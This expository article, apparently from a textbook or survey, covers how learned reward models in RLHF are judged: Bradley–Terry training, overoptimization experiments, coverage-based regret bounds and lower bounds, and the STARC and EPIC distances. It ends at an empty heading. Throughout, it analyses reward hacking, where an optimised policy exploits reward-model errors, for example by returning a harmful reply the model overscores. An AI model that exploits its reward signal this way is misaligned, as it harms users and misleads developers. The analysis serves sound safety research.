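# Worst-case guarantees and average-case evaluation for learned reward models

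## Learned rewards and two ways of judging them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a score estimating how good it is. Developers train one when they want outputs that people can recognise as good but cannot specify with a formula, such as good summaries of articles. They then adjust the system so that its outputs score highly. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made the success of ChatGPT possible and is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, describes RLHF alongside supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

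A reward model's score is always partly wrong because it is learned from a finite number of human judgements. A system trained to raise the score may therefore drift towards outputs that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. There are two broad ways to decide whether a reward model is good enough. Developers can prove that no error compatible with what is known could do much harm, or they can measure how well the model does on typical cases.

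### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on quality and easier to say which of two things is better, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, connects those picks to hidden scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

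When two replies have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one reply scores one point higher, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking it, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%.

Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small output layer that returns a single number to a language model, then training the combined model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

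The formula uses only the differences between scores so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, by its calibration (whether replies with a predicted 73% chance of winning do win 73% of the time) and by the behaviour it leads to.

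The picks are supposed to reveal the true reward, $r^*$, which is how good the reply actually is. Nobody observes it directly. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single true reward exists and treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Most of the theory uses the same simplification.

### Optimising a policy against the score

A policy is the rule that turns a prompt into a distribution over replies; here it is usually a language model. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the policy before optimisation, and it typically wrote the replies that the annotators compared. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the replies with high scores. Developers commonly maximise

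$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model. The second term is the KL penalty. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy and grows as the two diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Best-of-N draws $N$ replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no parameters, but the returned replies follow a different distribution from the drawn ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use an exact formula for the distance between the two distributions, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The distance is about 6 nats (units of information under the natural logarithm) for 1,000 draws and 10 nats for 60,000, the most they tried.

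We judge a policy $\pi$ by the average true reward it earns, $J(\pi)$. Its regret is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, the shortfall against a comparison policy $\pi^*$, which is often the best one available. If the comparison policy earns 0.9 and the trained one earns 0.6, the regret is 0.3.

No one can compute regret for a deployed system, because no one observes the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They treated the large model's score as the true reward, called the gold reward, which they could compute for any reply. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. But the gold reward is also a learned model, and it may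 make some errors that the smaller models also make and a person would not. If so, these experiments understate the problem.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible replies, all equally likely under the reference policy, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right, and the best nine of those have a reward of 0.9. The remaining reply is harmful and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a 1. The reward model is therefore correct on 99.9% of replies, has a mean squared error of 0.001, and puts about 99.8% of pairs in the right order. A tester who samples 500 replies from the reference policy has a 61% chance of missing the error. But a fully optimised policy always returns the harmful reply because it has the highest score, for a regret of 0.9. Best-of-N sampling returns the harmful reply whenever it is among the draws, which happens 1% of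 the time with ten draws, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand.

If the reward model had instead scored the harmful reply correctly and given a 0 to a middling reply worth 0.5, the error would have been harmless, because the optimised policy would return one of the best replies. The model's accuracy would still be 99.9%, so an average over the 1,000 replies does not distinguish this case from the first.

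With real language models the change is less stark, but it has the same cause. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the change as distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Training finds the reward model that best fits comparisons between the reference policy's replies. After some updates the policy produces different replies, and a different reward model would fit those better. If the architecture cannot represent the true reward exactly, the two reward models still differ even with unlimited comparisons from the reference policy. In a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, the reward model ranked actions accurately at first but lost accuracy as the policy changed, while the true reward rose and then fell.

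To correct this shift, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model partway through on the same labels, giving more weight to replies that the current policy favours. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method raised the share of summaries that the gold reward model preferred to the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from correcting the shift, because they also measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison, with one run per method, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

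More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues model replies as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy no longer raises this bound, and ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by only 2.3 nats. Independent rewards are a crude model of language, but a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their gold-reward experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

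### "For every" and "on average"

The two standards differ in logical form. A worst-case guarantee bounds a policy's regret by $L$ for every reward function in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains the reward functions that someone treats as possibly true. An average-case evaluation gives a reward model's mean error $e$ on cases drawn from the distribution $D$.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give a clean version of the first. They worked on planning problems in which a user can state only upper and lower bounds on each reward. For any policy they imagine an adversary who picks, from all the reward functions within those bounds, the one under which the policy loses most against the best alternative:

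$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{\pi'} \; \big[J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_r$ is the average reward when $r$ is the true one. They then look for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the result is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$, whichever function in the set turns out to be true. A Bayesian would instead put probabilities on the reward functions and average over them. Regan and Boutilier need no such probabilities.

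In the example of the 1,000 replies, suppose a developer knows that at most one score is wrong but not which. The uncertainty set then contains every reward function between 0 and 1 that agrees with the reward model on at least 999 replies. Always returning the top-scored reply has a maximum regret of 0.9, since the adversary can set that reply's reward to 0. Choosing at random among the ten top-scored replies cuts the maximum to 0.18. But if every score is right, the random choice has an expected reward of 0.91, compared with 1 for the top reply. The 0.18 figure holds only for this uncertainty set, so it no longer applies if two scores can be wrong.

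Theoretical work usually measures average-case error as the mean squared difference between the reward model and the true reward, over replies from the reference policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. Public benchmarks count correct choices instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right reply and three wrong ones, and for those it reports how often a reward model scores the right reply highest. Guessing gets 25%, and the best model in the paper's 2025 results averaged 84.1% over six subject areas.

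Computer scientists have long weighed the same choice for ordinary algorithms. According to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020), a good worst-case guarantee means users don't need to understand which inputs matter for their application. Average-case analysis does require that understanding, and Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that it can encourage solutions that overfit one assumed distribution. This risk is greater for reward models, because optimisation replaces the distribution on which they were tested. A worst-case guarantee avoids that problem but requires someone to justify the uncertainty set.

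Average-case evaluation and worst-case guarantees can also be combined. One can measure the learned reward's mean error, then bound regret over the uncertainty set of all true rewards compatible with that measurement. Huang and colleagues do this, and their bounds depend on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already produces the replies that a better policy would favour.

Neither form gives the probability that a training run ends with both a flawed reward model and a policy that exploits the flaw, which is the number a developer would most like to have. This probability is taken over everything that could vary between runs, including the sampled replies, the annotators' choices and the random seeds. Estimating it by repetition takes many runs, since twenty independent runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. When misbehaviour is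 rare, plain sampling cannot even measure how often one finished model misbehaves on a stated distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when the probability is far below one in $n$, a sample of $n$ almost always shows zero cases, whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the question through theory. They treat the true reward, the proxy reward (whatever stands in for the true one during optimisation) and the environment as random, and assume an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy reward perfectly. They prove that keeping average performance above a safety threshold $V$ requires the proxy reward to carry at least

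$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $v$ is roughly what an agent earns by maximising an arbitrary objective, $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable single outcome, and $\mathrm{Bern}$ denotes a weighted coin flip. With $V = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so 300,000 labels would fall well short.

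Those inputs are only illustrative, and the assumptions are strong. The main theorem makes the reward of each outcome independent of all the others, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a near-identical one, though an extension lets groups of outcomes share a reward. A reward model built on a language model also starts with information about human preferences from its training text, which adds to the available bits. Because the theorem concerns average performance under an assumed prior, it does not give a failure rate for an actual training pipeline.

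### What "practical" means

A method for judging or limiting reward error is practical if it passes four tests. First, someone must be able to check its assumptions. Checking the assumption that at most one score is wrong, for example, would require the true reward of all 1,000 replies. Second, its bound must not be vacuous. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 adds no information.

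The computation must also be feasible. The exact method of Regan and Boutilier repeatedly solves an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each combination of situation and action. This is feasible for a small planning problem but not for a language model, which has about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens if its vocabulary is 50,000 tokens. Finally, the resulting policy must still be useful. A policy identical to the reference policy cannot exploit the reward model's errors, but it also gains nothing from the reward model.

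Average-case evaluation has to meet the same tests. It is cheap and does not restrict the policy, but it is weakest on the first test, because a benchmark score is evidence about safety only if the test cases resemble the replies the policy will give after optimisation. Checking that requires fresh human judgements of the optimised policy's own replies, and the cost of such judgements is a large part of why developers train reward models.

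## From reward error to regret

Developers measure a reward model's error on replies from the reference policy, but regret depends on the replies of the final policy. Together, the measured error and the coverage coefficient bound the reward model's average error on the final policy's replies. The coefficient grows as the final policy gives more probability to replies that were rare under the reference policy.

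### The basic bound

Take a single prompt, and let $D(y) = |\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|$ be the size of the reward model's error on reply $y$. In the framework of Huang and colleagues, an algorithm can draw replies from the reference policy, look up their probabilities and see their scores under the reward model. The only guarantee about those scores is the mean squared error described earlier:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[D(y)^2\big]$$

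In what follows, "error" means $\varepsilon$, the square root of this quantity, which has the same units as the reward.

Another policy $\pi$ produces the same replies in different proportions. Its mean error is still an average over the reference policy's replies, provided each reply counts in proportion to how much more often $\pi$ produces it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, D(y)\right]$$

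This step, a change of measure, is exact as long as the reference policy gives some probability to every reply that $\pi$ can produce. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares) then separates the weights from the errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

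The coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$ equals 1 when $\pi$ matches the reference policy and is larger otherwise. A policy that always returns one reply, which the reference policy produces with probability $p$, has a coefficient of $1/p$.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely replies, the fully optimised policy always returns the harmful reply, so its coefficient is 1,000. The mean squared error is 0.001, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.001} = 1$. The reward model's error on that reply is also 1, so the bound is tight. This is because all of the error is on the reply the policy returns. In the harmless variant, the reward model undervalues a middling reply by 0.5. The bound for a policy that always returns a single top reply is then 0.5, although the reward model scores that reply correctly. The bound depends on the size of the error and not on its location, so it has to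 hold even if all of the error is on the reply the policy returns.

### Two policies need coverage

To get from the reward model's error to regret, add and subtract the scores that the reward model gives to the comparison policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]$$

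The first term is the amount by which the reward model undervalues the comparison policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the learned one. The middle term is zero or negative if the learned policy maximises the reward model's score. Applying the basic bound to the two outer terms gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

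In the example with the harmful reply, the three terms are 0, −0.1 and 1, which add up to the regret of 0.9. The entire loss comes from overvaluing what the learned policy does.

The comparison policy's coefficient depends only on that policy and the reference policy, so it stays fixed during training. The learned policy's coefficient starts at 1 and rises as optimisation concentrates probability on high-scoring replies. Best-of-$N$ makes each reply at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its coefficient is at most $N$, but unpenalised training has no such limit. The bound can therefore go from tight to useless even though the reward model and its test score haven't changed.

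This analysis comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from past records, such as logs of medical treatment, without trying anything new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces its "concentrability coefficients", the precursors of the coverage coefficient, to work by Munos and Szepesvári in 2008. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why the second coefficient was awkward. Requiring the records to cover a good policy is reasonable, but nobody directly controls which policy the algorithm will learn, so early results assumed that the records covered every policy it might return.

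That assumption cannot realistically hold for text. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint. Whatever the records contain, some policy then has a coefficient at least as large as the number of sequences. Text generation has this structure because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given passage. For replies of 100 tokens, the number of sequences is the $10^{470}$ given earlier.

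*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a weaker requirement, single-policy concentrability, under which the data need to cover only one policy, usually the best. Algorithms that work under this requirement rely on pessimism, which removes the learned policy's coefficient from the bound. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models by treating a whole reply as a single action. Their guarantee depends on how well the comparison data cover the comparison policy, and the bound is proportional to their squared coverage coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. If that coefficient doubles, keeping the same bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

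### A limit on every algorithm

If a better algorithm can remove the learned policy's coefficient, perhaps a still better one could remove the comparison policy's as well. Huang and colleagues prove that none can. For any algorithm, and any coefficient $C$ from 16 up to the largest that the reference policy allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most $C$ such that

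$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

To see why, suppose the reference policy draws uniformly from 100 replies and the reward model scores them all 0. The true reward is 0 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other, so the model's error is 0.01. The algorithm has no information that identifies the good reply. Any distribution it chooses gives at least one reply a probability of 1% or less, and that reply may be the good one. If so, the algorithm's regret is at least 0.099 against the policy that always returns the good reply. That policy has a coefficient of 100.

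The general proof also starts from a reward model that scores every reply 0, and it has two cases, depending on how far the algorithm's policy is from the reference policy. If the policy's coefficient is above $C/8$, the proof uses a true reward that is low on the replies the policy favours, so the policy earns less than the reference policy. If the policy is closer to the reference policy than that, the proof uses a true reward that is high on rare replies to which the policy gives little probability, so the policy earns less than a comparison policy that is further from the reference policy.

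The limit comes from a lack of information, since the theorem allows unlimited computing power and unlimited draws from the reference policy. Many true rewards are compatible with the same scores and the same error, and an algorithm that cannot tell them apart must give the same answer for all of them. Improving on the limit requires information from outside the framework, such as new labels on the replies in question or evidence about where the errors are. Within the framework, a pessimistic algorithm from the same paper matches the limit up to a constant factor. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses the limit as the benchmark for algorithms that must also satisfy a formal privacy guarantee.

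The theorem needs two qualifications. Its proof uses a true reward that leaves the fixed range the framework requires, since it is negative for some replies and can exceed the maximum for others. The formula must also fail once $C\varepsilon^2$ passes 16, because regret cannot exceed 1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The small case avoids this problem because, with $C$ equally likely replies, the hidden one is worth $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which stays within the range whenever the upper bound is informative.

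The other qualification, which matters more for safety, is that regret counts missed opportunities and harmful replies on the same scale. In the small case, an algorithm that copies the reference policy has a regret of 0.099 even though it makes nothing worse. The theorem therefore shows that when the reward model cannot distinguish good rare replies from bad ones, a policy can avoid the bad ones only by giving up the good ones. It does not show that every algorithm risks doing harm.

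### How large the coefficient gets

Because the bound grows with the square root of the coefficient, a hundredfold rise in $C$ requires a tenfold cut in error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the figures for a single term $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ are:

| Coverage coefficient | Bound when the error is 0.01 | Error needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.001 |
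| 190 million | 138 (vacuous) | 0.000007 |

At a coefficient of 10,000 the bound is vacuous, and a tighter analysis would not help. If one of 10,000 equally likely replies is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the reward model scores them all 0, the root-mean-square error is 0.01, yet no algorithm can avoid the possibility of near-total regret.

The last row shows what a modest change at every token can produce. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, and the trained policy picks one of them 66% of the time. The coefficient for that single choice is about 1.1. If the choices are independent, the coefficients multiply, and over 200 tokens they reach $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. Keeping the bound at 0.1 would then require an error of about 0.000007, which no affordable amount of human labelling could verify. If a reward model with that error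 were completely wrong about one in 19 billion replies sampled from the reference policy, it would have to be exactly right about all the rest.

Jiang and Xie call the same growth in offline reinforcement learning the "curse of horizon". They note that the product stays moderate only if the ratio at each step is within about $1/H$ of 1, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 200 tokens, a ratio of about 1.005 per token gives a product of about 2.7.

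The calculation is an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that tokens are independent. A trained policy may change a few decisions and leave the rest alone. If it shifts only 20 of the 200 tokens by the same factor, the coefficient is 6.7. If it learns to open with a particular phrase and then continues as the reference policy would, only the opening contributes to the coefficient. The coefficient grows with the number of separate choices that training has altered, and a longer reply allows for more of them.

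The bound also allows the reward model's error to vary arbitrarily from one reply to the next, which real errors may not do. Suppose the error depends only on whether a reply is long, and 10% of the reference policy's replies are long. For a policy that always writes long replies, the relevant coefficient is 10, however many tokens it has changed. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients like this one, which compare errors only over the functions that the model could have learned. These can be finite even when the ordinary ratio is infinite, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step can be "surprisingly loose" by comparison. They require an extra assumption about the form of the errors, and it is hard to say what would justify it for a reward model built on a large neural network.

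Huang and colleagues call the coefficient used so far average, or $L_1$-type, coverage. Uniform, or $L_\infty$-type, coverage replaces the average ratio with the largest one:

$$C_\infty^{\pi} = \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The average coefficient never exceeds the uniform coefficient, which is the maximum, and may be far below it. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy except on one reply, which has a probability of one in a million under the policy and one in a trillion under the reference policy. The average coefficient is then about 2, and the uniform coefficient is a million. Simple methods such as best-of-N have better guarantees when the uniform coefficient is small. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, think the uniform coefficient is unlikely to be bounded for the long replies of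 current models, unless the reward only marks replies as right or wrong.

In the right-or-wrong case, the two coefficients are equal if the comparison policy produces only correct replies, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. If 2% of the reference policy's replies are correct, both coefficients are then 50, regardless of reply length.

### Measuring coverage in a real model

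For the learned policy, a developer has both models and can compute the probability that each gives to any reply. The developer can therefore estimate its coefficient by drawing replies from the policy and averaging their probability ratios. But rare, extreme ratios dominate the average. In the 200-token illustration, a typical reply has a ratio of about 26,000, while the true average is 190 million. Around half of that average comes from replies that turn up less than once in 10,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 would usually give far too low an estimate. Such an underestimate is dangerous because it makes the bound look tighter than it is.

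A more basic problem is that if the comparison policy is the best policy under the true reward, no one can write it down or sample from it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *The Coverage Principle*, where they study how well a pre-trained model covers the distribution behind its training data. In general they cannot estimate this coverage because they do not know that distribution's probabilities. They note one exception, when the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. For reward models, tasks with checkable answers are another exception, because the reference policy's success rate gives the coefficient directly.

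One way to avoid the problem is to choose a comparison policy whose coefficient follows from its definition. An example is the policy that draws only from the best 1% of the reference policy's replies, as ranked by the true reward. No one can run this policy, but its coefficient is 100 for replies of any length. With an error of 0.01, its part of the bound is 0.1. However, we still don't know how good the best 1% is. If the reference policy almost never writes an excellent reply, a guarantee of coming close to its best 1% may be of little use.

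Chen and colleagues also have evidence that coverage need not worsen with length. They measure it with a coverage profile, the probability that a reply drawn from the target distribution is at least $N$ times as likely there as under the trained model. The profile measures how often this ratio reaches $N$, regardless of how far it exceeds $N$. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task with sequences of several lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile showed no dependence on it. This is encouraging for the comparison policy's half of the bound, since the result concerns whether a model can produce good replies at all. It does not bear on the learned policy's half, because the task has checkable answers and so no reward model to exploit.

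### Whether squared error is the right measure

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a reward model's mistakes, and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. They defend it as arguably the most common formulation and as a foundation for work on others. That is reasonable for a theoretical starting point, but a developer who gets a vacuous bound cannot tell whether the reward model is dangerous or whether it is safe and mean squared error describes it poorly.

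Sriraman and Block object more strongly to squared error, because doubling every score changes it without changing which reply scores highest. It is also unclear whether the true reward means anything beyond its ranking of replies if annotators only ever compare them. They propose measuring how often the reward model disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of replies from the reference policy. They judge the resulting policy by its win rate, the chance that its reply beats one from the reference policy.

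Under these definitions they prove a different lower bound. For any algorithm, there are rewards and a comparison policy for which the regret in win rate is at least a constant times

$$\min_{M}\;\big\{\, M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M \,\big\}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is the pairwise error. The term $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the share of the comparison policy's probability that is left over after capping each reply at $M$ times its probability under the reference policy. A small $M$ leaves more of the comparison policy out of reach, and a large $M$ multiplies the error. Coverage still determines how much damage a given error can do, so the central conclusion does not depend on measuring mistakes by their squares.

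The pairwise version is closer to the data developers collect, but it loses information that matters for safety. A win rate records that a reply lost but not by how much, so a slightly dull reply and a dangerous one can count the same. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in true reward, so knowing that a reward model ranks almost every pair correctly is not enough to tell how much true reward a policy trained on it would lose.

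## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A useful distance between two reward functions is positive only when they can disagree about which of two policies is better. Researchers have defined such distances, mainly for sequential decision problems, and have proved bounds relating them to regret.

### Why numerical distance misleads

The usual numerical distance, $L_2$, is the square root of the summed squared differences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that it can misrepresent how differently two reward functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. If the rewards are all tiny, a function is very close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

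Suppose a prompt has three possible replies with true rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Here are three reward models, with their distances from the true reward:

| Scores for the three replies | Ranking | $L_2$ distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | correct | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 | top two swapped | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | reversed | 0.03 | 1 |

The only model with the right ranking scores worst of the three on $L_2$. The last column gives a STARC ("standardised reward comparison") distance, a kind proposed by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues.

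### How a STARC metric works

In a sequential problem, a reward function scores each transition from a state $s$, through an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Three kinds of change leave the order of all policies intact:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which no policy can influence.
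- Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, paying 1 in both is equivalent to paying 2 in one and nothing in the other.

No other change preserves the order of policies, except by combining these three. A STARC metric therefore removes them before it compares anything. It replaces each reward function with a standard version, $c(R)$, that is the same for all functions differing only by shaping and redistribution. It then divides by the size of that version to remove scale, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the version with the smallest $L_2$ size and halve the result, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

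$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|_2} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

With a single prompt and no later decisions, subtracting the mean gives the smallest version of a reward function. The true rewards in the table become (−0.01, 0, 0.01), and dividing by their length gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The same steps turn the rewards from the model that swaps the top two replies into (−0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference between these two vectors has length 1, and the distance is half that, 0.5.

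The smallest version takes a lot of computation in larger problems. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues offer one that takes less, which they call value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It uses any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and estimates the future reward $V(s)$ that this policy earns from each state. It then replaces each reward with the average of $R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')$ over the next states $S'$ that the action can lead to. This requires only samples from the environment.

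### Upper and lower bounds on regret

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees low worst-case regret. Let $J_1$ be the average reward under the true reward function $R_1$, and $J_2$ the average under the proxy $R_2$. Soundness means that some constant $U$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for all reward functions and every pair of policies where the proxy rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The bound covers any move that the proxy would approve, including moves that stop short of its optimum. The model that swaps the top two replies shows why this matters. Fully optimising it means returning the second reply, which loses 0.01, or half of the available range. But the model also gives the same average score, 0.51, to always returning the third reply and to choosing evenly between the first two. A move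 from the former to the latter loses 0.015, three-quarters of the range.

A distance is complete if the reverse bound holds, meaning that for some positive constant $L$, there are always two such policies with a loss of at least $L$ times the range times the distance. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, for example by setting the distance between any two non-identical functions to 1, but that distance rates harmless differences as highly as harmful ones. Completeness rules this out by requiring a large distance to correspond to a large possible loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

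Those factors can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the reward model is wrong only about one harmful reply. If the other true rewards are spread evenly up to 0.9, the STARC distance is about 0.06, but full optimisation loses the entire range of true reward, so $U$ must be at least 17. With a million replies and only one error, the distance falls to 0.002 and $U$ must exceed 500. A STARC metric based on the largest single difference avoids this growth, but measuring it requires finding the reward model's worst error.

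### The earlier EPIC metric

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had already proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes potential shaping, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. For a single prompt with equally weighted replies, EPIC gives exactly the STARC distances in the table.

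In sequential problems the two can differ, because EPIC does not remove redistribution. It can therefore assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. It can also make the worse error of assigning almost no distance to reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders. This happens when a small reward function and its negative are each added to the same large component, one that only moves reward between an action's possible next states. The two sums still rank policies in opposite orders, but as the component grows, their correlation approaches 1 and their EPIC distance approaches 0. EPIC is therefore neither sound nor complete in the sense above.

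Gleave and colleagues left redistribution in because whether it is harmless depends on how the environment behaves, and they wanted a distance that would remain meaningful in a new environment. In one of their examples, two reward functions for a small grid have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds but different ones when the robot can slip. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, whereas a test on the reliable grid alone would show no difference.

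They also prove a regret bound for optimal policies:

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Here $K$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution, much like the uniform coverage coefficient. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can reach 4,096. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, regret cannot exceed 40. The bound drops below 40 only for EPIC distances under about 0.00003, so it is vacuous for any realistic reward model, even in a problem this small.

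### How well the distances track regret

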